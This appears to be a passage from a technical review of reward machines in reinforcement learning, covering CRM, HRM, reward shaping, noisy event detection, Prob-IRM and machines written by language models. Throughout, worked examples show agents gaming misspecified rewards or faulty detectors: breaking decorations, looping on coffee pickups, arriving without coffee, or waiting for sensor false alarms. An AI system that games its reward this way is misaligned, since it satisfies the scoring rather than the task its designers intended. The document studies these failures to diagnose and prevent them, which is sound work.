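An option has its own estimates, which depend only on the environment state and the action:

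$$q_{u,u_t}(s,a) \xleftarrow{\alpha} r_{u,u_t} + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u,u_t}(s',a')$$

The reward $r_{u,u_t}$ is the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus $r^+$ if the step takes the machine to $u_t$ or a penalty $r^-$ if it takes the machine to a different state. The option ends as soon as the machine leaves $u$. HRM updates all options after every step, using the same replaying idea as CRM.

The higher-level policy updates its estimate when an option ends. If the option ran for $k$ steps and collected a discounted reward of $R$, the update is

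$$q(s,u,u_t) \xleftarrow{\alpha} R + \gamma^k \max_{u_t'} q(s',u',u_t')$$

where $s$ is now the state in which the option started and $s'$ the one in which it ended.

HRM can learn a worse route because each option is trained only to reach its own edge. In the earlier example with two coffee stations, the near one is 3 steps away and the far one is 8, but using the near one makes the whole delivery longer. With $r^+ = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the option for fetching coffee gets a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at the near station and $0.9^7 = 0.48$ at the far one, so it learns to go to the near one. The return for the whole delivery is then 0.19 instead of 0.28. The higher-level policy can't correct this because the machine has only one edge for picking up coffee, so HRM has only one option for it.

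A designer could give each station its own proposition and its own copy of $u_1$. HRM would then learn one option for each station, and the higher-level policy could choose the better trip. The extra state would only give Q-learning more to learn.

### Shaping rewards calculated from the machine

Potential-based shaping assigns a number $\Phi$, the potential, to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$ to the reward for each step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine by pretending that the agent can produce any label it likes at every step. They repeat the update

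$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_{\sigma}\,\bigl[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\bigr]$$

until the values stop changing, then set $\Phi(u) = -v(u)$. Terminal states have a potential of 0. The method works only for simple reward machines, since it ignores the environment.

For the coffee machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent could earn 1 immediately from $u_1$, so $v(u_1) = 1$. From $u_0$ it would need one more step, so $v(u_0) = 0.9$. The potentials are therefore $-1$ and $-0.9$, and the step rewards become:

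| Step | Machine's reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in $u_0$ | 0 | $0.9(-0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09$ | 0.09 |
| Pick up coffee | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 0.9 = 0$ | 0 |
| Stay in $u_1$ | 0 | $0.9(-1) + 1 = 0.1$ | 0.1 |
| Break a decoration in $u_0$ | 0 | $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration in $u_1$ | 0 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 1.0 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | $0 + 1 = 1$ | 2.0 |

This machine looks badly wrong if you read only the last column. Breaking a decoration gives ten times as much reward as a careful step, and picking up coffee gives less than standing still.

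The returns are fine, however, because almost all of the shaping terms cancel. Each step adds $\gamma\Phi$ for the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts $\Phi$ for the same state with one more factor of $\gamma$. Only the starting potential is left, which is why every policy gains exactly 0.9:

- Waiting forever returns $0.09 + 0.9(0.09) + 0.81(0.09) + \dots = 0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$.
- Breaking a decoration on the first step returns 0.9.
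- Picking up coffee on step 2 and breaking a decoration on step 4 returns $0.09 + 0 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9$.

The 12-step delivery, at 1.214, is still the best policy.

The designer could make the agent perform worse by "correcting" the rewards for breaking decorations to 0. Suppose the robot slips onto a decoration on step 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise completes the 12-step delivery. Under the original machine, trying is worth $0.6 \times 0.314 = 0.19$ and waiting is worth nothing. Under the corrected machine, trying is worth $0.6 \times 1.214 + 0.4 \times 0.09 = 0.76$ and waiting is worth 0.9, so the agent would learn to stand still.

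A step limit can also prevent the cancellation. If training ends the episode when time runs out but doesn't give that ending a potential of 0, the final correction is missing. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 100 steps, waiting in $u_0$ returns 0.63, while breaking a decoration returns 0.99. An agent that can't reach the office in time would then do best by breaking a decoration. The designer can fix this by treating the time-out as a terminal state with potential 0 when calculating the last shaping reward.

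### The founding experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in their 2022 paper, using correct machines and perfect labels. The table shows which method produced the best final policies in each test and the average computing time per run.

| Test | Runs | Best final policies | Time for product / CRM / HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 60 | CRM | 2.9 / 32.1 / 38.6 seconds |
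| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 10 maps, 6 runs each | CRM | 1.3 / 49.2 / 62.4 minutes |
| Water world (moving coloured balls), ten tasks | 10 maps, 2 runs each | CRM | 3.1 / 23.4 / 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah (running robot), laps | 20 | CRM, about 9 laps | 7.7 / 6.4 / 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, reach the last marker | 20 | HRM, under 90 steps | 7.1 / 7.4 / 5.7 hours |

CRM and HRM both did better than learning on the product in every test. HRM tended to learn faster at first, but CRM usually overtook it. In the lap task, HRM completed about 6 laps because it ran at full speed to each turning point and then needed several steps to stop, while CRM learned to slow down beforehand.

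The last test was designed to suit HRM. Only the last marker gives a reward, so when CRM replays a step in other machine states, it rarely finds one. CRM reached the end in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. HRM's options received a bonus at every marker, and running to each marker as fast as possible is close to the best way to reach the last one.

"Worse" here can mean only slightly worse. The 2022 paper scored agents by average reward per step, so an agent that takes 104 steps when 100 would be enough gets 0.96. The 2018 paper's discounted score would give the same agent 0.66 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

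On the grids, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse. In the water world, it made every method worse. Shaping is guaranteed not to change which policies are best, but a neural network still has to learn the new values.

These comparisons give each method the same number of steps in the environment, which favours methods that do more computing per step. On the Minecraft-like grid, a CRM run took about 38 times as long as a run on the product. If the environment is a fast simulator, ordinary Q-learning could use that time to take many more steps. On a physical robot, steps are slow to collect, so CRM's advantage matters more. The lap task is the strongest evidence that extra computing time can't easily replace what the graph provides, since learning on the product was still no better than random there after 30 million steps and more than three days.

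### What each method does with a faulty edge

The analysis below is based on the update rules because there are no experiments on deliberately damaged machines to draw on. It uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and the office building from the earlier examples.

Q-learning on the product learns about a faulty edge only when the agent takes that edge. If the machine wrongly gives a bonus of 0.2 for every pickup, for example, the agent may deliver coffee correctly for a long time before it finds the loop.

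CRM finds the loop sooner. The first time the agent steps onto the station, the machine is in $u_0$, but CRM also records that the same step would have earned 0.2 in $u_1$. If all estimates start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for stepping onto the station in $u_1$ becomes 0.1. As soon as the agent steps off with its first coffee, going back looks better than any action with an estimate of 0. CRM uses the faulty edge after every step that matches its guard, even if the machine has never been in the state that edge leaves. This may help the designer notice the bad behaviour, because it appears early.

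If the agent stores its estimates in a table, a faulty edge out of an unreachable machine state does no harm, because the estimates for reachable states don't depend on it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all machine states, so errors learned for an unreachable state could affect the estimates for the others.

HRM's behavior is harder to predict because its bonus changes the value of each edge. With $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$, the values from the office grid experiments, the option for delivering coffee receives a reward of 2 at the office instead of 1. This can hide faults in the machine. If the office is 6 steps from the station, delivering is worth $2 \times 0.9^5 = 1.18$ to the option, while collecting coffee forever is worth 0.95. HRM therefore delivers the coffee, although Q-learning and CRM would eventually learn to collect it forever.

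The bonus can also make HRM misbehave when the machine is correct. In the earlier building, a penalty of 0.25 for breaking a decoration was just large enough to make the agent go around it. HRM's delivery option goes around only if the penalty is above about 0.45, so with a penalty of 0.25 it takes the shortcut and breaks the decoration.

| Machine | Product Q-learning and CRM, after enough training | HRM with $r^+ = 1$ |
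|---|---|---|
| No decoration guards in $u_1$ | break the decoration | breaks the decoration |
| Penalty of 0.25, correct in this building | go around | breaks the decoration |
| 0.2 for every pickup, office 6 steps away | collect coffee forever | delivers |
| 0.2 for every pickup, office 10 steps away | collect coffee forever | collects coffee forever |
| Cost of 0.1 per step, no penalty for a decoration | smash the nearest decoration | delivers |

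Toro Icarte and colleagues also leave out options for edges that lead back to the same state or into a rejecting state, because no good policy in their tests needed them. This saves time but assumes the machine is correct. If the machine is faulty, the highest-reward behaviour may include one of those edges, which the higher-level policy cannot choose. A designer who tests a machine only with HRM could therefore miss a fault that appears after switching to CRM.

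Shaping doesn't change which behaviour a faulty machine rewards most, but the values calculated for shaping can reveal some faults. With a bonus of 0.2 for every pickup, the calculation gives $v(u_1) = 2$. A delivery from $u_1$ pays only 1, so the designer can see that something else pays more. However, the calculation ignores distances, so it misses faults that depend on the map. With a bonus of 0.09, it gives $v(u_1) = 1$, which equals the reward for a delivery, so nothing looks wrong. But if the office is 10 steps from the station, collecting coffee forever is worth 0.43 and delivering only 0.39.

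Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, tested wrong guidance alongside a correct reward. They trained agents to collect flags in a maze and added potential-based rewards for following a plan, but some plans included one to three flags that didn't exist. The shaping left the best policy unchanged, yet across ten repetitions of each test, agents with wrong plans performed suboptimally throughout 50,000 episodes. This is probably because every later stage of such a plan assumed the agent already had the missing flag, so the plan gave no guidance beyond that point. Agents that could check for the flag and revise the plan caught up with agents given correct plans after a few hundred episodes. A reward machine used only for shaping could cause the same problem.

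### When a correct machine doesn't teach the task

An agent can also get stuck when the behaviour that brings the most reward is the one the designer wants. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, trained a cart to balance a pole, move left to region A and then move right to region B and stay there. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Moving on to B brought more reward than staying at A, and the cart still received 2 per step on the way. Even so, in some of the ten training runs with PPO, the cart stopped at A and collected around 800 per episode instead of 3,000.

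Adding a second machine solved this. It ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so this cut at most the last 100 steps of a stuck episode. All ten runs then reached about 3,000.

The same paper compared PPO with and without a reward machine on grids where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, the average score was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. Each figure comes from only five runs, and the average without the machine was 0.18 on the smallest grid but 0.97 on the next largest. With the machine, the agent received both a record of its progress and rewards for the machine's transitions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

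A very small penalty can have a large effect on learning. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen used a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to explore and remember what it finds. They tested five kinds of neural network with memory, with ten runs each:

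| Reward | Success rate without an exploration bonus |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the end | 14–20% |
| The same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path | 0% |
| The same as the first, plus a tiny reward for revisiting known squares | 2–7% |
| The same as the first, plus 0.1 for forward progress | 26–75% |

The penalty and the reward for revisiting squares don't change the best policy, but both discourage the mistakes the agent needs to make to find the path. An exploration bonus, an extra reward for unfamiliar observations, raised the success rate with the penalty back up to between 13% and 59%. But one of the two bonuses made four of the five networks perform worse when the agent was already getting rewards for progress.

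Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to explain these results, not to train the agents. They distinguish rewards that fail to teach the agent what to remember from rewards that make useful exploration look unrewarding. Their experiment suggests that small penalties on a reward machine's edges can keep an agent from ever learning the best policy, even when a calculation correctly shows that the penalties leave that policy unchanged.

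### Newer methods and applications

Several newer methods extend counterfactual experiences. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. For each recorded episode, the method adds one copy for every automaton state and a relabelled version of each copy, so an automaton with four states produces eight artificial episodes. The method is meant for robots with continuous movements, where rewards are especially rare.

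*About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines so that tasks can include deadlines. Its counterfactual updates replay each step with different clock readings and waiting times. The experiments left out replays in other machine states to isolate the effect of these timing updates. On a taxi task and a task of crossing a frozen lake, the updates significantly raised returns and shortened the time agents took. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) still uses QRM to train the agent while another part of the program learns the reward machine.

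In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues apply a reward machine to driving in a simulator. Their machine has four states, for keeping or changing lanes at a safe or unsafe distance from other cars. It gives a reward for speed in the two safe states and nothing in the unsafe ones. The full system also includes a gate that blocks unsafe actions and a set of mappings that adapt the rules and actions to different roads. They removed one part at a time and tested each version on a two-lane road where other cars sometimes forced their way in:

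| Version | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Full system | 92.9% |
| Without the reward machine | 87.1% |
| Without the gate and its separate networks | 38.8% |
| Without the mappings | 37.7% |

The reward machine helped, but the other parts contributed much more to safety. The machine doesn't use its memory, because its state depends only on the current positions, speeds and target lane. A machine with a single state could therefore give the same rewards, so the result supports clearly written reward rules more than rewards that depend on history. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all cars, so the test doesn't cover detection errors.

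No published work appears to use a reward machine to train a language-model agent. Work that combines the two instead uses models to produce the machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward machines for other agents, and *RM-VLM* (2026) produces them from task descriptions in ordinary language.

A reward machine could still score a language-model agent on, for example, whether it ran the tests before submitting its code, but CRM would be less useful there. Such an agent usually sees a record of its earlier actions, which already determines the machine state. Replaying a step as if the tests had not been run would pair that machine state with a record showing that they had been run, a combination that never occurs.

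## When the events are detected wrongly

A reward machine with the right states, guards and rewards can still go wrong, because it receives labels rather than the events themselves. If the labelling function reports coffee where there is none, the reward machine for the coffee task moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and later rewards the agent for delivering nothing. If the labels are used to compute the training reward, wrong labels change which behaviour earns the most. If the training reward is correct and the labels only tell the agent which state the machine is in, the reward still favours the right behaviour, but the agent has to act without knowing how much of the task it has done.

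### How often a good sensor is wrong

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an example on an office map of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. The coffee sensor has a sensitivity of 99%, so it fires on 99% of the steps with coffee. It also has a specificity of 99%, so it stays silent on 99% of the steps without coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability that coffee is there when the sensor fires is

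$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65.$$

The sensor is rarely wrong on any one square, but false alarms can come from 106 squares and true ones from only two. An office sensor of the same quality is right only 48% of the time when it fires, because the map has a single office.

This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to be on any square. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee might spend one step in ten at a coffee station, and when the same sensor fired, it would be right 92% of the time. A detection is therefore more likely to be correct late in training than at the start.

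The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the episode. If the sensor has an independent 1% chance of misfiring at each step, a 100-step episode has at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. A single false alarm can leave the coffee machine in the wrong state, because it has no edge from $u_1$ back to $u_0$.

### Wrong labels in the reward

An agent can exploit a detector most easily when the detector makes the same error every time. Suppose the coffee detector always registers a fire extinguisher as a coffee station, and the extinguisher stands on a clear 9-step route from the start to the office. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking past it to the office returns $0.9^8 = 0.43$, while the real 12-step delivery in the earlier building returns 0.314. The agent learns to arrive without coffee, and more training makes this more likely.

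Random errors are often less harmful than consistent ones. In the same building, the 8-step route over the decoration is worth 0.478 if the detector misses the decoration and 0 if it doesn't. If each crossing has the same independent chance of a miss, the agent prefers this route only when that chance is above 66%. But if the decoration is a glass vase that the camera never detects, the agent breaks it every time, as it did when the designer forgot the guard.

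Random false alarms can still change the best policy if the agent has time to wait for one. Suppose it starts in the office, the only coffee station is 60 steps away, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the coffee sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. Waiting in the office for a false alarm gives a return of about 0.50. Setting out for the coffee gives about 0.44, even if the agent turns back at the first false alarm.

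False "decoration" alarms work differently because they end the episode. At 1% per step, they have the same effect on the choice of route as multiplying the discount factor by 0.99. With $\gamma = 0.999$, they raise the chance of failure an agent would accept to save ten steps from 1% to about 10%.

### A hidden machine state

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that loses reward for running a red light. Slush on the camera, glare from the sun or a truck in front can prevent the car from telling whether the light is red. They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. Here, the hidden part includes the reward machine's state.

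*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this formulation. The full state is still the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ from the product, and the machine still moves according to the true labels. The agent sees only its observations and the output of an imperfect detector. During training it receives the true rewards, which might come from a person or from better laboratory instruments, but the finished policy has to work without those rewards.

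In this setting, the choice of detector provably doesn't change the best policy. The detector calculates its output from observations the agent already has, so in principle the agent could do the same calculation itself. A better detector only makes a good policy easier to learn.

Access to the true labels, by contrast, can raise the best achievable return. In one of their examples, a hidden fact fixed at the start of the episode determines which of two actions gives a reward of 1 on every step. An agent whose labels reveal this fact gets 1 per step, while an agent without them can only guess and gets 0.5 on average. If the agent can observe the whole environment state, the true labels add no information, because its history already determines them.

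### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Li and colleagues compare three methods on a task in which a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. Some squares contain iron pyrite, which the robot can't tell from gold, so it has only a probability that each square contains gold.

The simplest method treats the most likely label as correct. If the robot digs on a square that it believes has a 0.6 probability of containing gold, the method records that the robot has gold. That square actually contains pyrite, and the error stays in the record for the rest of the episode.

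Updating a belief step by step keeps a probability for every machine state. If $\tilde u_t(u')$ is the current probability of state $u'$ and $P_t(\sigma)$ is the detector's probability for label $\sigma$, the new belief is

$$\tilde u_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u',\,\sigma} \tilde u_t(u')\,P_t(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u',\sigma) = u],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When the robot digs on a square with a 0.3 chance of gold, its belief that it has gold becomes 0.3. If it digs there again, the belief rises to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and after ten digs it is 0.97. But the square either has gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs. The update would be right if the robot had dug on ten different squares whose contents were unrelated.

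The coffee sensor has the same problem. Parac and colleagues calculate that an agent that stays on one square while the sensor keeps firing raises its belief in $u_1$ from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. The correct belief depends on why the sensor errs, and the step-by-step update is wrong in both of the cases below (calculated here as an illustration):

| Readings on one square | Correct belief if the square always gives the same reading | Correct belief if each reading errs independently | Step-by-step update |
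|---|---|---|---|
| Fires once | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Fires twice | 65% | 99.5% | 88% |
| Fires, then stays silent | cannot happen | 1.9% | 65% |

When errors are independent, a second reading is evidence about whether the first was right, so a second reading that detects nothing should almost cancel an earlier detection. The update can't do this, because it treats each reading as a new event and the machine has no edge back to $u_0$. Li and colleagues use the same feature to prove that no detector, however good, can make this update correct in every partially observable environment.

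The third method predicts the machine state directly from the whole history. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to do this from recorded episodes labeled with the true machine state. It can learn that ten digs on one square count only once. Only this method can always give the correct belief if its predictor is ideal. The two simpler methods can also be correct with ideal detectors if the agent observes the full environment state. With imperfect detectors they can still fail, as they do on the gold grid, which is fully observable.

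### How the three methods behaved

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the gold grid and three harder environments. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and returns home. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The penalty for running a red light comes only when it gets home. In Kitchen, the agent must make sure three chores are done. Each has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the agent can't see them until it enters the room. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car must touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name and then enter a portal.

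In the three harder environments, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels, and trained each agent eight times.

| Environment | Most likely label | Step-by-step belief | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold grid | often digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly on the same squares | digs on several squares |
| Traffic Light | often reverses through the red light | waits for green | waits for green |
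| Kitchen | does the chores | often stays outside the kitchen | does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

In Kitchen, the step-by-step method treats every step as a new one-in-three chance that each chore is done. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it gives each chore a 98% chance of being done, so the agent has no reason to go in. Using the most likely label happens to work here because it records every chore as undone, which is often wrong but sends the agent into the kitchen. In Traffic Light, using the most likely label records no violation, because the light is red less than half the time.

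In Traffic Light, the true rewards still penalised running the red light, so the best policy was still to wait for green. The agent failed to learn this policy, probably because the penalty came long after the offence and the agent's record did not include the offence. In Colour Matching, the detectors were least reliable at the edge of a pillar's range, so the agents learned to reduce their uncertainty by driving closer.

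In every environment, the method that predicts the machine's state from the whole history performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress, but they didn't have the detectors trained on 2,000 labelled episodes, so the comparison favours the reward machine. In the gold grid, Li and colleagues also built the whole-history method by hand, with a rule to ignore repeated digs. In the other environments, it needs data labelled with the true states of one particular machine, so a new task needs a new predictor. The two simpler methods can reuse a general detector, and in Traffic Light GPT-4o worked nearly as well as a specially trained one.

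### How Prob-IRM works

Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) learns a reward machine from noisy labels while it trains the agent, instead of starting with one. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that stored its estimates in tables. The 2026 version uses PPO and also handles continuous environments.

Both versions assume the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is supervising. The 2026 version also fixes the rewards at 1 for success, $-1$ for a failure that ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so it only has to learn the states and guards.

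Each episode produces a noisy trace that gives a probability for every proposition at every step. Prob-IRM turns it into ten ordinary traces by randomly including or omitting each proposition according to its probability. If coffee has a probability of 65% at some step, six or seven of the ten traces will include it there on average. The method then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats. It also cuts finished traces short to get examples of incomplete episodes.

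**Penalising unexplained examples.** A logic-based learning program called ILASP searches for the machine that minimises the length of its rules plus a penalty for every sampled trace it classifies wrongly. The penalty is larger for traces that appear often among the samples, so ILASP can ignore a rare misreading if explaining it would need an extra edge. Prob-IRM also balances the weights of successes, failures and incomplete episodes, because a random agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee.

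A trained agent takes nearly the same route each time, so its recent traces no longer show other ways to succeed or fail. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra examples from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the usual weight.

**Tracking a belief.** The agent's policy takes in the environment state and a belief over machine states, which Prob-IRM updates at each step with the formula above. The reward on each step is the increase in the believed probability of the accepting state minus the increase in that of the rejecting state, so wrong labels affect the reward as well as the agent's record of its progress. Suppose a coffee reading is 80% reliable and the office sensor is perfect. An agent that picks up coffee and delivers it gets a reward of 0.8. If it first stays at the coffee station for a second reading, its belief that it has coffee rises to 0.96, and so does the reward.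 At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the agent maximises its discounted reward by staying for two extra readings, although they don't help it deliver the coffee.

**Relearning.** After each episode, Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the known outcome. The error is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the belief gave to that outcome. If the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 55%, ILASP searches for a new machine. Prob-IRM adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the old one, and then restarts the policy from scratch. A minimum number of episodes must pass between attempts.

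Even a correct machine can exceed this threshold if the sensors are poor. With the 99% sensors from the Bayes example, the probability that one coffee reading and one office reading reflect a real delivery is only $0.65 \times 0.48 = 0.31$, which gives an error of about 1.2.

**Shaping.** Each machine state gets a potential equal to the number of states minus its shortest distance to the accepting state. Prob-IRM averages these potentials over the belief and adds the usual shaping reward. In the paper's coffee machine, $u_0$ and $u_1$ have the same potential because a label containing both coffee and office leads directly from $u_0$ to success. Picking up coffee therefore earns no more shaping reward than standing still. The potentials of the terminal states also aren't 0, so the shaping terms don't fully cancel, and the agent gets an extra reward for success and a large extra penalty for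 failure.

### What the Prob-IRM experiments found

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three tasks in the water world of moving balls. They compared it with agents that had a correct hand-written machine; with ISA, which learns machines but assumes clean labels; and with Recurrent PPO, which has a memory but no machine. Depending on the noise level, the probability that a detection was correct was 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors in the task where either can come first.

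| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noisy labels | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matches the hand-written machine | much worse | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | matches it | worse still | fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | solves it at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | doesn't converge | fails |
| Red, green, blue | close to the hand-written machine | much worse | learns slowly |
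| Red before green, blue at any time | matches it | much worse | learns slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | solves it at every level | fails | fails |

The noise in these tests is milder than it sounds. If coffee is as rare as in the Bayes example, 80% reliable detection requires a sensor with sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%, so the worst sensor tested is better than the 99% one in the paper's example. The 2024 version went as low as 50% reliability with one noisy sensor and did badly on the harder tasks. With all the relevant sensors noisy, Parać and colleagues found that training at 50% didn't finish within 24 hours, and they put the limit for reliable use at about 75%.

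ISA is the fairest comparison for the effect of noise, since it usually did well with clean labels. Recurrent PPO failed the office tasks even with perfect sensors, and it didn't receive shaping rewards, so its failures are weak evidence about the effect of noise. But ISA also failed the four-colour task without noise. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their own set-up, which gave ISA so many examples at once that it ran out of time.

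With noisy labels, the correct machine isn't always the best one for training. When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with learned machines did better than those with the correct one. On every step, the correct machine allows a small chance that coffee and the office have both been detected, which would complete the task. These chances add up until the estimated probability of completion is high enough that the method ends the episode early. This probability grows more slowly with the learned machines.

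Other tests showed the method's limits. With every detection 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Longer tasks have more readings that can be wrong, so error-free examples of success become rare. In another test, detectors trained on 1,000 random episodes replaced the simulated sensors. Neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-written machine reached the best performance, though Prob-IRM was only slightly worse. Treating any proposition above a fixed probability as true worked well with a threshold of 0.7 and 80% reliable detections, but with a threshold of 0.9 this approach rejected every detection and learned nothing.

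### Limits of Prob-IRM

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings inflate the belief but say this had little practical effect in their experiments. But their scores use undiscounted returns, so a few wasted steps at the coffee station would not lower them. Parac and colleagues also point out that the whole-history method needs perfect labels for its training data, which may not exist.

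Prob-IRM can also learn a machine that leaves out a necessary event. If the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee station, a machine that requires only "visit the office" fits every success, and ILASP selects it because it is shorter. That machine would reward an agent for arriving without coffee in a building where another door lets it bypass the coffee station.

The penalties on unexplained examples can also keep the method from settling on one machine. In a task where visiting either A or B counts as success, it can switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, because the penalty for an extra edge is larger than the penalty for leaving half of the examples unexplained. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since each switch eventually needs exponentially more episodes than the last.

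The assumption about endings is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. On the coffee task, someone has to know for certain whether the agent delivered coffee or broke a decoration, even though the sensors for those events are noisy. That person could also supply the true training rewards that Li and colleagues assume. Prob-IRM uses knowledge of the outcome to correct the machine but still trains the agent on rewards calculated from its own beliefs.

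### Deliberately false labels

Little has been published on attackers who falsify labels. Parac and colleagues cite the 2023 thesis on adversarial attacks for the finding that wrong labels can greatly reduce performance by making agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong objective. Li and colleagues report that Nodari and Cerutti also found existing reward-machine algorithms brittle under noisy labels but offered no remedy.

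Neither the belief methods nor Prob-IRM was designed to handle an attacker. Their probabilities come from how often a detector errs by chance, while an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most harm. A low average error rate gives little protection, since one false label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Prob-IRM might detect a persistent attack, because its beliefs would stop matching the known outcomes. But it responds to a mismatch by learning a new machine, so it could replace a correct machine with one that fits the false labels.

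## Reward machines written by language models

A large language model can write a reward machine from a task description in plain language. The designer types "deliver coffee to the office without stepping on a decoration", and the model returns propositions, states, guards and rewards. The agent also needs a labelling function. The language model can write one as program code, or a second model can label camera images.

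A program can check some of these outputs without knowing what the designer wanted:

| Output | What a program can check | What it can't check without more information |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions | whether the guards use only listed propositions | whether the list leaves out something important |
| States and guards | whether exactly one guard is true for each label | whether the machine describes the intended task |
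| Rewards | whether any cycle has a positive total reward | whether the amounts suit the building |
| Detector code | whether it runs and returns true or false | whether its answers are correct |

The extra information could be a machine written by an expert, a map or a set of labelled examples. Suppose the designer types only "deliver coffee to the office" and the model returns a machine that leaves out decorations. It could pass every check in the middle column, and the agent would still learn to break a decoration on the shortest route.

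### From a sentence to a trained agent

*ARM-FM* covers the whole process, with GPT-4o writing the machines in its main experiments:

1. The designer supplies a description of the task and a picture of the environment.
2. A generator model writes the machine, Python code that detects each event, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".
3. A critic model reads the result and suggests corrections.
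4. The generator writes a new version, and the two models repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.
5. The agent trains on the product, with the machine's rewards added to the environment's own.

The instructions help the agent reuse what it has learned. In an ordinary product, the agent sees only which machine state it is in, and $u_1$ in one machine is unrelated to $u_1$ in another. With instructions, the agent's policy receives an embedding of the instruction, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. An agent that has learned to pick up a blue key for one task can therefore use that skill in another. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third, made up of familiar subgoals, without further training.

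The generated machines made several difficult tasks learnable. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys and locked doors, agents achieved near-perfect reward on three long tasks. The same learning algorithm made no progress without a machine, even with a bonus for exploring, and a language model that chose the actions itself also made none. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. PPO consistently completed the whole sequence when it had the machine, but made almost no progress without it.

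Each of these results is an average of only three runs, and the agents without a machine received no rewards for subgoals. The results show that the machines were good enough to train on, but not how they compare with hand-written ones. The detector code also relies on the environment's source code, as *RM-VLM* points out, and a physical robot would not have that advantage.

### Where people had to correct the machines

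*ARM-FM* lists the corrections that people made:

| Environment | Human correction |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | none; a person confirmed the machine after three rounds |
| UnlockPickup | add an edge for dropping the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | none |
| KeyCorridor | add rewards along the way |
| Minecraft-like world | none |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 machines | none; a language model judged the machines |
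| Meta-World, robot-arm tasks | rescale some of the rewards |

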